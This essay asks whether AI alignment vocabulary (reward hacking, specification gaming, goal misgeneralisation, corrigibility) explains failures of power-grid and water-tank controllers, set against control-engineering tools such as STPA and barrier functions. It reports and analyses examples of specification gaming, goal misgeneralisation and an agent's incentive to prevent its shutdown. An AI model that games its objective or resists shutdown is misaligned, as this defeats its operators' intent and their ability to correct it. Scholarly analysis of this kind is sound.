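# Goals and misalignment as terms for the failures of automatic controllers in power grids and water systems

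## How grid and water controllers work, and the alignment terms in dispute

Power grids and water systems rely on automatic controllers, which are devices or programs that read measurements, such as a water level or a voltage, and set equipment such as pumps, gates, valves or generators. Many controllers follow a fixed rule or a short formula of a kind that engineers have used for generations. Others compute their actions by optimising over a model of the plant. A few learn from data, such as the program that now adjusts the chemical doses at the drinking-water plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, Canada.

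AI safety researchers have developed terms for systems that follow the letter of an instruction but miss its purpose, or that resist correction. The best known are reward hacking, specification gaming and corrigibility. These terms were coined for AI agents, but people who build controllers have started to use them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide to training by reward, calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue, not only an alignment issue". It gives the example of a drone that collects its reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), about a program that reroutes power by switching, describes its trouble with rewards as a challenge of "Objective Alignment". The program controlled the grid better when its training reward depended only on whether the grid kept running than when the reward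 was built from line loads and penalties.

Control and safety engineers already have terms for most plant failures, such as a wrong model, a missing limit, a badly tuned loop or a failed sensor. Whether the newer terms explain anything the older ones miss is an open question, and it matters in practice because the diagnosis affects what engineers repair. An engineer who diagnoses reward hacking in a pump controller will rewrite the reward, which will not help if the actual fault is a level sensor that has drifted by half a metre.

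### Feedback in one water tank

A single storage tank is enough to show how these controllers work. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 100 square metres. A pump fills it and the town drains it. The level *h* obeys a volume balance:

A · dh/dt = q_in − q_out

Here A is the floor area, q_in is the flow from the pump, and q_out is the flow to the town. If the pump delivers 50 cubic metres an hour more than the town draws, the level rises by half a metre in an hour.

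A waterworks doesn't control how much water the town uses, so a pump run on a timetable will eventually empty the tank or overfill it. A feedback controller prevents this by measuring the tank's level, comparing it with the level people want, called the setpoint, and adjusting the pump's flow according to the difference. It does this without information about why the level changed. It pumps more whether the level falls because of a hot afternoon or a burst main, although more pumping may be the wrong response to a burst main.

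### Four controllers for the same tank

The simplest controller for this tank starts the pump when the level falls to 2 metres and stops it at 4. If the pump delivers 200 cubic metres an hour and the town draws a steady 100, the tank fills for two hours, drains for two hours and starts again. A person wrote the rule that determines all of the controller's behaviour. The program only compares numbers, and after installation it stays the same until somebody edits a threshold. When such a rule fails, an engineer can read all of it and look for the line that was wrong for the conditions.

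A variable-speed pump allows something smoother. A proportional-integral (PI) controller sets the flow from the present error *e*, which is the setpoint minus the measured level, and from the error accumulated over time:

q_in = K_p · e + K_i · ∫ e dt

Suppose the setpoint is 3 metres, K_p is 100 cubic metres an hour for each metre of error, and the town uses 100 cubic metres an hour. With the first term alone, the pump supplies that flow only when the level is a metre too low, so the tank settles at 2 metres. The second term removes the remaining error. It grows for as long as the level is low, and the tank settles at 3 metres, where the error is zero and the accumulated term supplies all of the flow. If K_i is 25, this takes an accumulated error of 4 metre-hours. A person chooses the setpoint and the two gains, K_p and K_i, and the controller computes the flow. The accumulated sum changes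 every second after installation, but the formula and the gains do not.

Neither controller can prepare for a future change, such as electricity doubling in price at seven each morning. Model predictive control (MPC) can, because it uses a model of the plant to optimise a plan over a limited future period. It carries out only the first step of the plan, then optimises again. If the tank's level is 3 metres at five in the morning, the cheapest plan might be to match demand until six, pump at full power until seven to raise the level to 4 metres before the price rises, and then leave the pump off until nine. The controller carries out the first step, measures the level again and computes a new plan. If people wake early and draw more water than forecast, the new plan will start the heavy pumping sooner.

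For MPC, a person writes the model (here the volume balance and a demand forecast), the objective (here the electricity bill) and the limits on level and flow. The optimisation then produces the plan, which may surprise the people who set up the problem, although they can inspect the model, objective and limits. After installation, the plan changes at each step while the objective and limits stay fixed. Some installations also refit the forecast or the model to new data.

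Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller from trial or recorded data so that it collects as much numerical reward as possible. For the tank, a designer might give one point for every five minutes with the level between 2 and 4 metres and subtract the cost of electricity. The designer also lists the measurements and the available actions, and supplies a simulator or a stock of plant records. The training algorithm then adjusts a policy, a function from measurements to actions that usually takes the form of a neural network. As van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the quantity to maximise is the expected discounted return:

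V = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

Each *r* is the reward at one step, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A trained policy might well fill the tank before seven in the morning, but it would contain no written rule to do so, and an engineer could not find one by reading the network's weights.

A grid example shows how much depends on the few lines that people do write. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample reward for a voltage controller. The controller earns a positive reward when every voltage is within 5% of its nominal value. It receives a penalty if any voltage is outside that band but all are within 20%, and a large penalty if any is more than 20% off or the grid calculation fails. Designers can add other terms, such as one for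 the energy that the network loses as heat.

RL also differs from the other three in that the controller may keep changing after installation. Some operators freeze the policy, which then behaves like any other fixed function, while others let it keep learning. Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue for continued learning, using data from a working drinking-water plant that records 480 sensor values a second. River water changes with the spring thaw, upstream rain and farming along the banks, and the plant has no sensors for those causes. A program that kept updating its predictions of the plant's readings did better than an identical one that stopped learning when it went live. However, if a controller keeps learning, a review at commissioning covers only the controller as it was that day.

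### Where each kind runs today

Fixed rules and proportional-integral (PI) loops are standard in both power grids and water systems. PI control, often with a third term for the error's rate of change, holds flows and pressures in treatment works, and a similar loop brings a grid's frequency back to its setpoint after a power station trips. Newer methods mostly run above these controllers and send them setpoints. In *Operational Predictive Optimal Control of Barcelona Water Transport Network*, for example, Pascual, Romera and colleagues use model predictive control (MPC) to compute flow setpoints for the regulatory controllers beneath it.

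Water utilities have used MPC for years. In the Netherlands in 2012, predictive controllers that use demand forecasts managed 57% of all supplied water, with energy costs 5.2% lower. Most of the other Dutch systems used conventional level-based control, which is similar to the two-threshold rule.

The clearest live case in power grids is NAZA, a set of zone controllers that the French transmission operator, RTE, has installed on its 63 and 90 kilovolt lines, where wind and solar farms can overload the network. Parisot (2025), in *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, presents them as closed-loop model predictive control (MPC) in operation. Each controller covers about ten substations and acts within seconds, following setpoints from a central optimisation that looks minutes to days ahead. Below this layer, protection devices act within milliseconds as a last resort to protect equipment and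 people. According to the French energy regulator, CRE (2025), NAZA controllers temporarily cut renewable output when there is a surplus, and their number rose from 3 at the end of 2022 to 15 at the end of 2024. CRE's yearly targets for new ones would bring the total to 65 by the end of 2028. *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment* (Straub, Olaru and colleagues, 2018) goes further with a research design that combines batteries and output cuts in one predictive controller, tested in simulation on RTE data.

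RL is used much less. Its best-documented live use in either sector is at Drayton Valley, a town of about 8,000 people. The work began with a small pilot plant inside the town's treatment works, according to the University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener, more efficient* (2020). The controller sets the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes impurities clump together so a filter can catch them. Operators used to adjust the dose by hand, and Janjua and colleagues note that treatment plants typically change it no more than once a day. The software, from the company RL Core, adjusts it continually as sensor readings come in. Hemmadi (2025), in *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*, reported that the software also varies how often the filters are washed, that it runs on servers at the plant, and that operators set the range it can operate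 within.

Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports 13% less chemical use and 15% less water wasted in washing the filters. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* reports the same 13% reduction in chemical costs and says the plant's average response time fell from twelve hours to one. Neither account describes a controlled trial, and river water that was easier to treat that season could explain part of the saving. The case is stronger evidence that a learned controller can run a public water plant within limits set by people than it is of how much the controller saves.

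Amii's *From Research to Reality* counts three similar installations at water and wastewater plants in Alberta and British Columbia. Amii is a research institute where the company's founders are fellows. Alberta Enterprise (2025) names Edmonton's wastewater plant as one user. According to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, the company's current product starts from a year or two of plant records and keeps adapting after installation, and operators can take manual control at any time. One founder explains that an operator knows when a football game is on and will raise the load, which is information the software lacks.

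Advisory software falls between live control and pure research. It recommends a setting, and a person decides whether to use it. Hemmadi describes how the firm Basetwo provides such software to makers of chemicals and medicines and is working towards direct control. Many researchers see a similar role for RL in grid control rooms. Van der Sar and colleagues present it as help for operators, who now often rely on experience to clear an overloaded line.

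Almost all research on RL for power grids has so far been done in simulation. In 2019 RTE started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, and it published the simulator behind them. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 39 tasks, built on that simulator with RTE and two other grid operators, Germany's 50Hertz and Britain's National Grid ESO. In each task, a controller must keep a simulated grid running for a month in five-minute steps, either by switching connections or by changing what generators produce. The reward is a weighted sum of survival, spare capacity on the lines, and cost. Shi and colleagues, some of whom work for the operator of New England's grid, tested voltage controllers on a model of that grid with about 21,000 nodes. They still call practical deployment "nascent".

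Water researchers also have test beds. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) mentions a 2025 competition on chlorine dosing whose successful entries ranged from fixed rules to deep reinforcement learning.

In at least one related case, a controller's success in simulation transferred poorly to a real plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compared an RL controller with a rule-based one on the same industrial plant. Over 90 simulated days, the RL controller was cheaper, at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8. In a three-day live test, it cost slightly more, at 8.6 cents against 8.3, and missed its temperature target by 3.5 degrees, compared with 1.1 for the rule-based controller. Three days is a short trial, but results from a simulator and results from a plant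 are still different kinds of evidence.

Designers seldom let a learned controller act alone. In the heating and cooling of buildings, where RL has a longer record, *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) finds that RL rarely replaces the lower layer outright, and that a conventional controller still adapts the learned action to the limits of the equipment. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) applies the same idea to a simulated grid, where a fixed layer checks each action before it takes effect. When a plant with such layers fails, the fault may lie outside the learned part.

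### The borrowed terms

The AI terms all depend on a gap between what people wanted and what they specified. A controller's specification consists of the objective or reward, the limits and the rules that people formally give it.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), who had collected about 60 examples, define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without the intended outcome. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Something similar could happen with the water tank. The reward described earlier doesn't include the reserve that the town's fire service counts on, and pumping into a fuller tank takes slightly more energy. The controller might therefore hold the level just above 2 metres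 all day, collecting every point but leaving the town without that reserve.

Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" more broadly than an engineer would. They include the choice of training environment, so a robot that exploits a bug in its simulator also counts as gaming the specification. By their definition, a pump controller that learned from a faulty model of the tank had a faulty specification, while a control engineer would say that the model was wrong. Some of the dispute over these terms comes from this difference in how people use the word.

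Reward hacking is specification gaming by a system trained or optimised on a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits Amodei and colleagues with describing it in 2016 as one of several concrete problems in AI safety, and Skalse and colleagues with formally defining it in 2022. Their definition depends on whether optimising the written reward can lower the true one. Of the four tank controllers, RL fits the term most naturally. The term could also apply to MPC if one counts an objective as a reward. It doesn't obviously apply to the two-threshold rule, which optimises nothing.

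Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which a learned system competently pursues the wrong aim in new conditions although its training reward was right. Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in 2022, with a program that played a video game. In training, the coin it had to collect always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ran skilfully past it to the far end. A tank controller trained only on working days might likewise learn to follow the clock instead of the water level, and fill the tank at the usual time on a holiday, when people are still asleep. It is hard to say whether such a small program is pursuing an aim or is simply a bad fit outside its training data.

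Corrigibility is a system's disposition not to resist being corrected, overridden or shut down. Nate Soares and three co-authors introduced the term to AI safety in 2015. They worried that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Pump controllers have always had manual switches, and the tank controllers above have no action that can affect the switch.

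### What "non-agentic" means, and three questions for a term

The word "agent" causes confusion. In reinforcement learning it means any program that selects actions and receives rewards, so RL Core can sell a "dosing agent". In current discussions of AI it means a system with far wider abilities. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes language-model agents for power systems that interpret requests in ordinary language, look up knowledge about the grid, use outside solvers and coordinate work over many steps. The paper contrasts these agents with older models for forecasting, optimisation and control.

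In this dispute, a non-agentic controller is one with a fixed set of measurements and actions and no general ability to plan, reason or choose its own tasks. All four tank controllers fit this definition. MPC computes a plan, but only for the pump, over a set number of hours and against an objective that someone else wrote. The dosing controller at Drayton Valley learns, but it cannot choose to do anything other than dosing. Some non-agentic controllers may still be more goal-directed than others.

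Three questions can settle whether an AI term helps explain a particular failure: does it identify the cause correctly, does it predict something that the engineering account does not, and does it point to a different repair? Calling a failure "reward hacking" attributes it to the reward, which is wrong if the sensor failed. A possible example of a new prediction comes from Krakovna and colleagues, who state that a better learning algorithm can make a slightly wrong specification more harmful because it finds solutions that a weaker one would miss.

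Shi and colleagues describe a mild case to which both vocabularies apply. They trained voltage controllers that adjusted transformer taps. Grid operators prefer to move as little equipment as possible, but the first version of the reward did not include this preference. One controller made 16 or 17 tap changes in 9,828 of 10,000 test cases. After the researchers added a reward for each piece of equipment left alone, a controller never made more than 16 changes and most often made 10. "Misspecified reward" correctly identifies the cause, and so does the engineering description, that the objective lacked a term for control effort, which textbook designs routinely include. Both descriptions lead to the same repair, so anyone who prefers the AI term would have to justify it by the predictions it makes.

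## The case that any optimised controller can be misaligned

The broadest argument for using the AI terms is that any controller that optimises can be misaligned, because misalignment needs only an objective, something that pursues it, and people who wanted something else. On this view, the controller doesn't need a mind. The idea that a machine can have a purpose without a mind is older than AI research and comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines.

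### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to define purpose from the outside, by comparing what goes into an object with what comes out. Wiener and Bigelow came to the subject after trying to build a wartime device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

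"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, the goal. The paper makes this idea more exact by concentrating on negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal is used to correct the action. A target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully by this definition, but a clock does not, because its hands move towards no final condition, even though people design it for a purpose.

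By this test a pump on a timetable has no purpose, like the clock. The two-threshold rule and the proportional-integral (PI) controller do have a purpose, because they act on the measured level. Model predictive control (MPC) belongs to a more advanced class that Rosenblueth and colleagues called predictive. Their example is a cat that runs to where the mouse is going to be. An MPC controller that fills the tank before the price rises does something similar.

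Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition was vague but kept it because they found it useful. The definition also does not cover misalignment. They analysed a machine that steers towards a moving light, overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, and swings wider each time until it misses. The machine fails even though its goal is right. A control engineer would say that the loop lacks damping and would retune it.

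Seventeen years later, Wiener (1960) added the missing element, a goal that differs from what people want. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* describes a bottle factory run for maximum productivity, which may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another example, a machine learns military strategy from war games and wins on points while sacrificing national survival, because the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses the article to introduce what AI researchers now call the alignment problem. Because the bottle factory needn't learn, Wiener's worry already covered ordinary automation.

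### Goals as a way to predict behaviour

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, ascribed to a thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He considered such an ascription legitimate if it conveys the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought the thermostat's beliefs were legitimate but unnecessary, since people can understand a thermostat without them, and he included the case partly as a provocation.

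McCarthy expected more benefit with complicated programs. An engineer might trace a fault faster by first asking which false belief would explain it, then looking for the code behind that belief. McCarthy's own central heating shows the limits of this method. When it grew too hot upstairs, McCarthy asked whether one thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or another that the water was. Neither did, and a plumber found that a valve had stuck. Talk of beliefs helped to separate a false reading from a failed action, but the terms "sensor fault" and "actuator fault" would have done the same, and the goal had been right.

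*Intentional Systems* (1971), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. One can work out what its circuits will do (the physical stance), follow its program (the design stance), or assume that it will make the best move for its goals, given the information it has (the intentional stance). The best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so only the intentional stance was practical. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) concludes that a system only has to be reliably predictable in this way to be a believer in the fullest sense. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is a matter of fact.

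On this account, a goal is whatever makes behaviour predictable. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) similarly defines a goal as a summary description of what an entity is attempting to achieve, and asks whether the description is useful. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that applies Dennett to AI safety, recommends that researchers stop debating whether a system is an agent and instead ask how much sense it makes to treat it as one.

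Whether knowing a water tank controller's goal helps predict its behaviour depends on the controller. The two-threshold rule starts the pump at 2 metres, and nobody needs a goal to predict that. Goals do help predict controllers that use model predictive control (MPC) or reinforcement learning (RL). Someone who knows that the objective is to minimise the electricity bill, and that the price doubles at seven, can predict that the tank will be well filled at seven without running the optimisation or reading a neural network's weights.

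However, Dennett matched each stance to a job. The intentional stance suits someone playing against a chess computer, the design stance suits someone redesigning it, and the physical stance suits someone repairing it. Engineers at a water utility mostly redesign and repair controllers, so by this account the design and physical stances usually suit them better.

### The argument from imperfect objectives

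The standard definition of specification gaming requires even less of a system than Dennett does. It refers only to a literal specification and an intended outcome, so the system need not have a plan, a belief or any awareness of the difference between them. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes a "standard model" of AI in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. He points out that control theorists do this too when they minimise a cost function, and his use of "agent" includes thermostats. The danger in this model comes from combining a highly competent machine with people who cannot completely specify what they want, whether or not the machine is conscious.

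The argument uses two functions of *x*, a way of running the plant. V(x) measures how well *x* serves people, and U(x) is the score *x* gets under the specification.

1. Designers cannot write down V in full, so they give the controller a stand-in, U.
2. Within the controller's reach there is some *x* for which U(x) is high and V(x) is low.
3. A controller that searches for the highest U will choose that *x* if it scores better than what the designers had in mind, and a stronger search is more likely to find it.

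A more thorough search can turn a gap in a specification into a failure, as with the tank whose specification leaves out the fire service's reserve. Suppose that the reserve requires a level of at least 2.5 metres, that electricity costs the same all day, and that the pump draws from a source 30 metres below the tank floor. A crude program compares levels of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 metres and picks 2.5 because it is the cheapest to hold, which happens to meet the fire service's requirement. A better program with the same specification compares every centimetre and picks 2.01, just above the lower limit. This reduces the lift from 32.5 metres to 32.01 and saves about 1.5% of the energy, but it leaves the fire service 49 cubic metres short.

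This outcome occurs only if the omitted need conflicts with the score. If a coming price rise had made it cheaper to fill the tank, the better search would have protected the reserve by accident. The argument therefore shows that an incomplete specification can do harm, but not that it always will. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) makes the much stronger claim that, for every utility function defined so far, a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually reach a state with a high score but extremely low intended value. A pump controller is not that intelligent, and it can reach only a few states.

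Every controller needs a stand-in for its real objective, and that stand-in can leave something out. The two-threshold rule uses 2 and 4 metres as a stand-in for a reliable supply. But the rule does not search, so if its thresholds are wrong, it makes the same error every day, and a faster computer does not make the error worse. "Gaming" is therefore a poor description of this failure. The same is true of a PI controller with the wrong setpoint.

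A controller that follows a fixed rule can still be misaligned if the rule was optimised during design. An engineer might choose its thresholds by running thousands of simulations before installation, and the thresholds that score best may do so because of an error in the simulator. Similarly, *Discovering Agents* (2022) counts a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it.

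MPC meets all the conditions of the argument without learning, because it searches at every step. Learning adds the separate risk that the trained controller will pursue something other than U. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) disputes the common assumption that training produces a model that satisfies its learning objective. For a pump, failing to satisfy that objective could be harmful or helpful, since a policy that optimises U poorly may also miss the loophole.

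Most, but not all, of the evidence for this argument comes from systems that learn. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the researchers who built them. Some of the surprises were discoveries, and others were solutions that met the letter of a task but missed its intent. Dharna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to search in general as well as to reinforcement learning (RL), but call models trained with RL exceptionally prone to it. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how often an ordinary objective goes wrong.

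A concession by Thorstad (2026), a sceptic about AI catastrophe, also supports applying the argument to simple controllers. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues that language models are less likely to exploit a badly worded goal because they have some grasp of morality and of what people mean. When asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, a model told Thorstad that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research. But Thorstad grants that drastic errors are easy to imagine where people must formalise a goal and hard-code it as a simple instruction, which is how engineers specify pump controllers. A language model might ask about a fire reserve missing from its goal, but a pump controller has no general knowledge from which to fill the gap.

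### Work that joins alignment and control

Some recent papers treat alignment and control as one subject. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that alignment research needs formal control theory, and lists specification gaming among the problems it could help with. Perrier suggests more precise models of the system and objectives that state their constraints and uncertainties. A toy example treats a language model's weights as the state of a plant, each training update as a control action, and a safety score as the measured output. The example shows that training a language model can be described in control terms, but not that doing so makes a real model safer.

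*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) similarly describes reinforcement learning from human feedback in terms of control. In this method, a reward model learned from people's judgements guides the training of the main model. The paper treats the reward model as a regulator of the main model, and concludes that the reward model's accuracy and coverage limit how well aligned the main model can be. A control engineer would recognise this limit, because a feedback loop cannot reliably be more accurate than its sensor.

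Both papers apply ideas from control theory to AI. This makes it more plausible that the two fields study the same kind of failure, but it gives control engineers no reason to adopt AI terms. If anything, it suggests that control theory has the better tools.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful proposal for plant engineers. It defines control as the "setting and getting of goals", where a goal is a desired state of the world. An entity, such as a water utility, sets the goals and uses a system to reach them. To be in control, the entity must be able to set and change its goals, and its system must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to cope with disturbances. The goals of any subsystems must also be sufficiently aligned with the overall goals and with one another.

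In the tank example, a drifted level sensor would be a failure of the loop, an undersized pump would be a lack of capacity, and the missing fire reserve would be misalignment. The scheme thus treats misalignment as a distinct kind of ordinary fault. It also covers two pump controllers that each meet their own specification but together drain the same well. None of these failures requires an intelligent subsystem, and Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control through AI far below superintelligence.

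### Whether a wrongly set thermostat is misaligned

Critics can object that a term this broad is trivial. A thermostat set to 30 degrees instead of 20 holds a temperature that nobody wants, so it would count as misaligned, as would every other badly adjusted machine. Dennett considered a similar objection, that a lectern could be described as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He answered that this description predicts nothing people did not already know. That standard gives little reason to treat the thermostat as an agent either. Dennett calls it a degenerate case, notes that the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank, and grants that engineers can understand it fully without ascribing beliefs to it.

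Thorstad compares several definitions of misalignment, which differ in how much they cover. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human point of view, a definition that covers the thermostat. Joe Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises specifically from problems with a system's objectives. This also covers the thermostat but excludes the drifted sensor and the stuck valve, so an engineer who learns that a controller is misaligned knows to check its specification instead of its hardware.

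Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts serious harm from misalignment needs a stronger definition of the word than the broad one. Under the broad definition, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, so it would be no surprise if most systems were misaligned to some degree.

Defenders of the term do best to accept that a thermostat can be misaligned, but to concede that where the error is a single wrong number, "misaligned" just means "wrongly set". A better thermostat set to 30 degrees by mistake would hold the room at 30 degrees more steadily. The term adds something only when a controller chooses among many actions, because calling it misaligned then implies that a better optimiser can raise the score and worsen the outcome. Engineers can test this by running the same specification with a stronger solver and recording a quantity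 that the specification leaves out, such as the water reserved for firefighting.

Defenders must also concede that many AI safety researchers use "misalignment" more narrowly. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls a system aligned, as a first approximation, if it "tries to do" what its designers or users want, and a pump controller probably doesn't try to do anything in that sense. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, restrict misalignment to cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. In one of their examples, an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. They class this as a mistake, for which they recommend standard safety engineering, including testing, staged deployment and shields that check each action.

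Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias that a model picked up in training. But a pump controller whose only inputs are a water level, a price and the time has no information about what its developers intended. By Shah and colleagues' definition, holding the tank at 2.01 metres is also a mistake, and an engineer could correct it by raising the lower limit to 2.5 metres.

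## The case that control engineering already has the right terms

The case against the AI terms "goals" and "misalignment" is that control and safety engineers can already explain controller failures in their own terms. On this view, engineers can use those terms to identify the cause, predict where similar failures will occur and find the repair, so a second vocabulary adds only confusion. For example, an engineer who raises a water tank's lower limit from 2 to 2.5 metres is correcting a requirement, and doesn't need a theory of the controller's goals to do it.

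### Accidents as missing constraints

The best-known version of that account comes from Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT. In her 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she argued that most explanations of accidents describe a chain of events that starts with a broken part or a person's mistake. Such explanations suit simple machines whose parts fail, but they work badly for software because in most software-related accidents the program does exactly what its engineers intended.

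Leveson treats safety as a set of constraints on how a whole system behaves. An accident happens when the system's controls fail to enforce one of those constraints. The controls include programs and valves as well as operators, managers, regulators and lawmakers. Each of these people sets limits for the level below and needs feedback about whether those limits hold.

One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave every control where it was if any fault occurred. One day a gearbox ran low on oil just after the computer had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at its low starting rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the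 air.

No component failed in this accident. The program's behaviour fits the definition of specification gaming, although the program did not optimise or exploit anything. Leveson attributes the accident to a missing constraint, so the repair is to require that the software always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. She considers such cases common. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes her as tracing nearly all serious software-related accidents of the previous twenty years to "requirements flaws, not coding errors".

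Leveson does use the word "goal". Following the cybernetician Ross Ashby, she names four things any controller needs: a goal, such as holding a setpoint; a way to affect the plant; a model of the plant; and a way to measure its state. In the water tank, only the forgotten fire reserve is a fault in the goal. The broken pump, outdated demand forecast and drifted level sensor are faults in the other three. The engineering objection is therefore to a vocabulary that centres on the goal when the other three can fail as easily, not to the word itself.

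### Four ways to fill a tank unsafely

Leveson also developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards before they cause an accident. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to a loss. For the tank, the losses might be a flooded site, a town without water and a fire service without its reserve. The hazards would then be a water level above 4 metres or below 2.5 metres.

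The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe and calls the list provably complete. The table applies the list to the command that runs the tank's pump.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller omits a necessary command | It leaves the pump off at 2.6 metres as the morning peak begins | Level too low |
| The controller gives a command that is wrong in the circumstances | It starts the pump at 4 metres while the town is asleep | Level too high |
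| The controller gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | It starts the pump an hour into the peak, when the level has already fallen too far | Level too low |
| The controller stops a continuing command too soon or keeps it up too long | It begins to refill a low tank on time but stops at 2.3 metres | Level too low |

Every entry has to state the circumstances, because engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe. For example, starting the pump is the right command at 2 metres but unsafe at 4.

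STPA begins with what people could lose, not with the controller's objective. A pump left off at 2.01 metres therefore appears in the table as an omitted command before anyone has chosen between a fixed rule, model predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning (RL). The method still depends on someone remembering to consider the fire service. Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more, often involving software. They developed the method, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence.

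In the last step, the analyst looks for causes. Suppose the pump stops at 2.3 metres. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists possible causes such as inaccurate measurements, delayed feedback, a wrong model of the process, conflicting commands from another controller, failed components, and flaws in the controller's decision-making that arose when people created, modified or adapted it. If the level sensor reads 20 centimetres too high, a technician recalibrates it, but if a second controller has closed the inlet valve, an engineer has to decide which controller has priority. STPA also covers a badly written reward, as a flaw in the controller's creation, but an analyst reaches it only after considering the other causes.

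Leveson and Thomas use some mental language themselves, as when they write that the software of Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999, "thought" it had landed. Its leg sensors had produced a false signal as the legs unfolded, and the program shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. But Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to describe an unsafe action in terms of the plant's true state, and to examine a controller's false "belief" afterwards as a possible cause. The belief is the stored value for the plant's state, which an engineer can look up. McCarthy searched for the fault in a central heating system in a similar way, but the engineering method also covers the stuck valve.

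### Safe sets and barrier conditions

STPA produces constraints written in words. For some of them, control theory provides an inequality that a computer can check many times a second, and a proof that a plant that satisfies it will never cross the limit. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to work by the mathematician Mitio Nagumo in the 1940s.

The method needs a function h(x) of the plant's state x that measures the margin of safety. It is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the tank's upper limit of 4.0 metres, with L now standing for the water level, the margin is

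h = 4.0 − L

Nagumo's condition applies only at the limit itself, where the margin must not shrink any further. The modern condition applies everywhere, and slows the plant down as it approaches:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

The engineer chooses the constant α, which sets how sharply the plant has to slow. If the level is 3.6 metres and α is 0.5 per hour, the margin is 0.4 metres and may shrink by at most 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 metres an hour, so the level may rise no faster than that. Over a floor of 100 square metres, the pump may therefore deliver at most 20 cubic metres an hour more than the town draws, or 120 if the town draws 100.

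At 3.8 metres, the permitted rise is 0.1 metres an hour, and at 4.0 metres it is zero. If the controller always raised the level at the maximum permitted rate, the margin would shrink from 0.4 metres to 0.24 after an hour and 0.15 after two, but would never reach zero. If a disturbance pushed the level to 4.1 metres, the margin would be negative, and the inequality would require the level to fall by at least 0.05 metres an hour. With an α of 2, the pump could raise the level by 0.8 metres an hour at 3.6 metres and would have to slow more sharply later.

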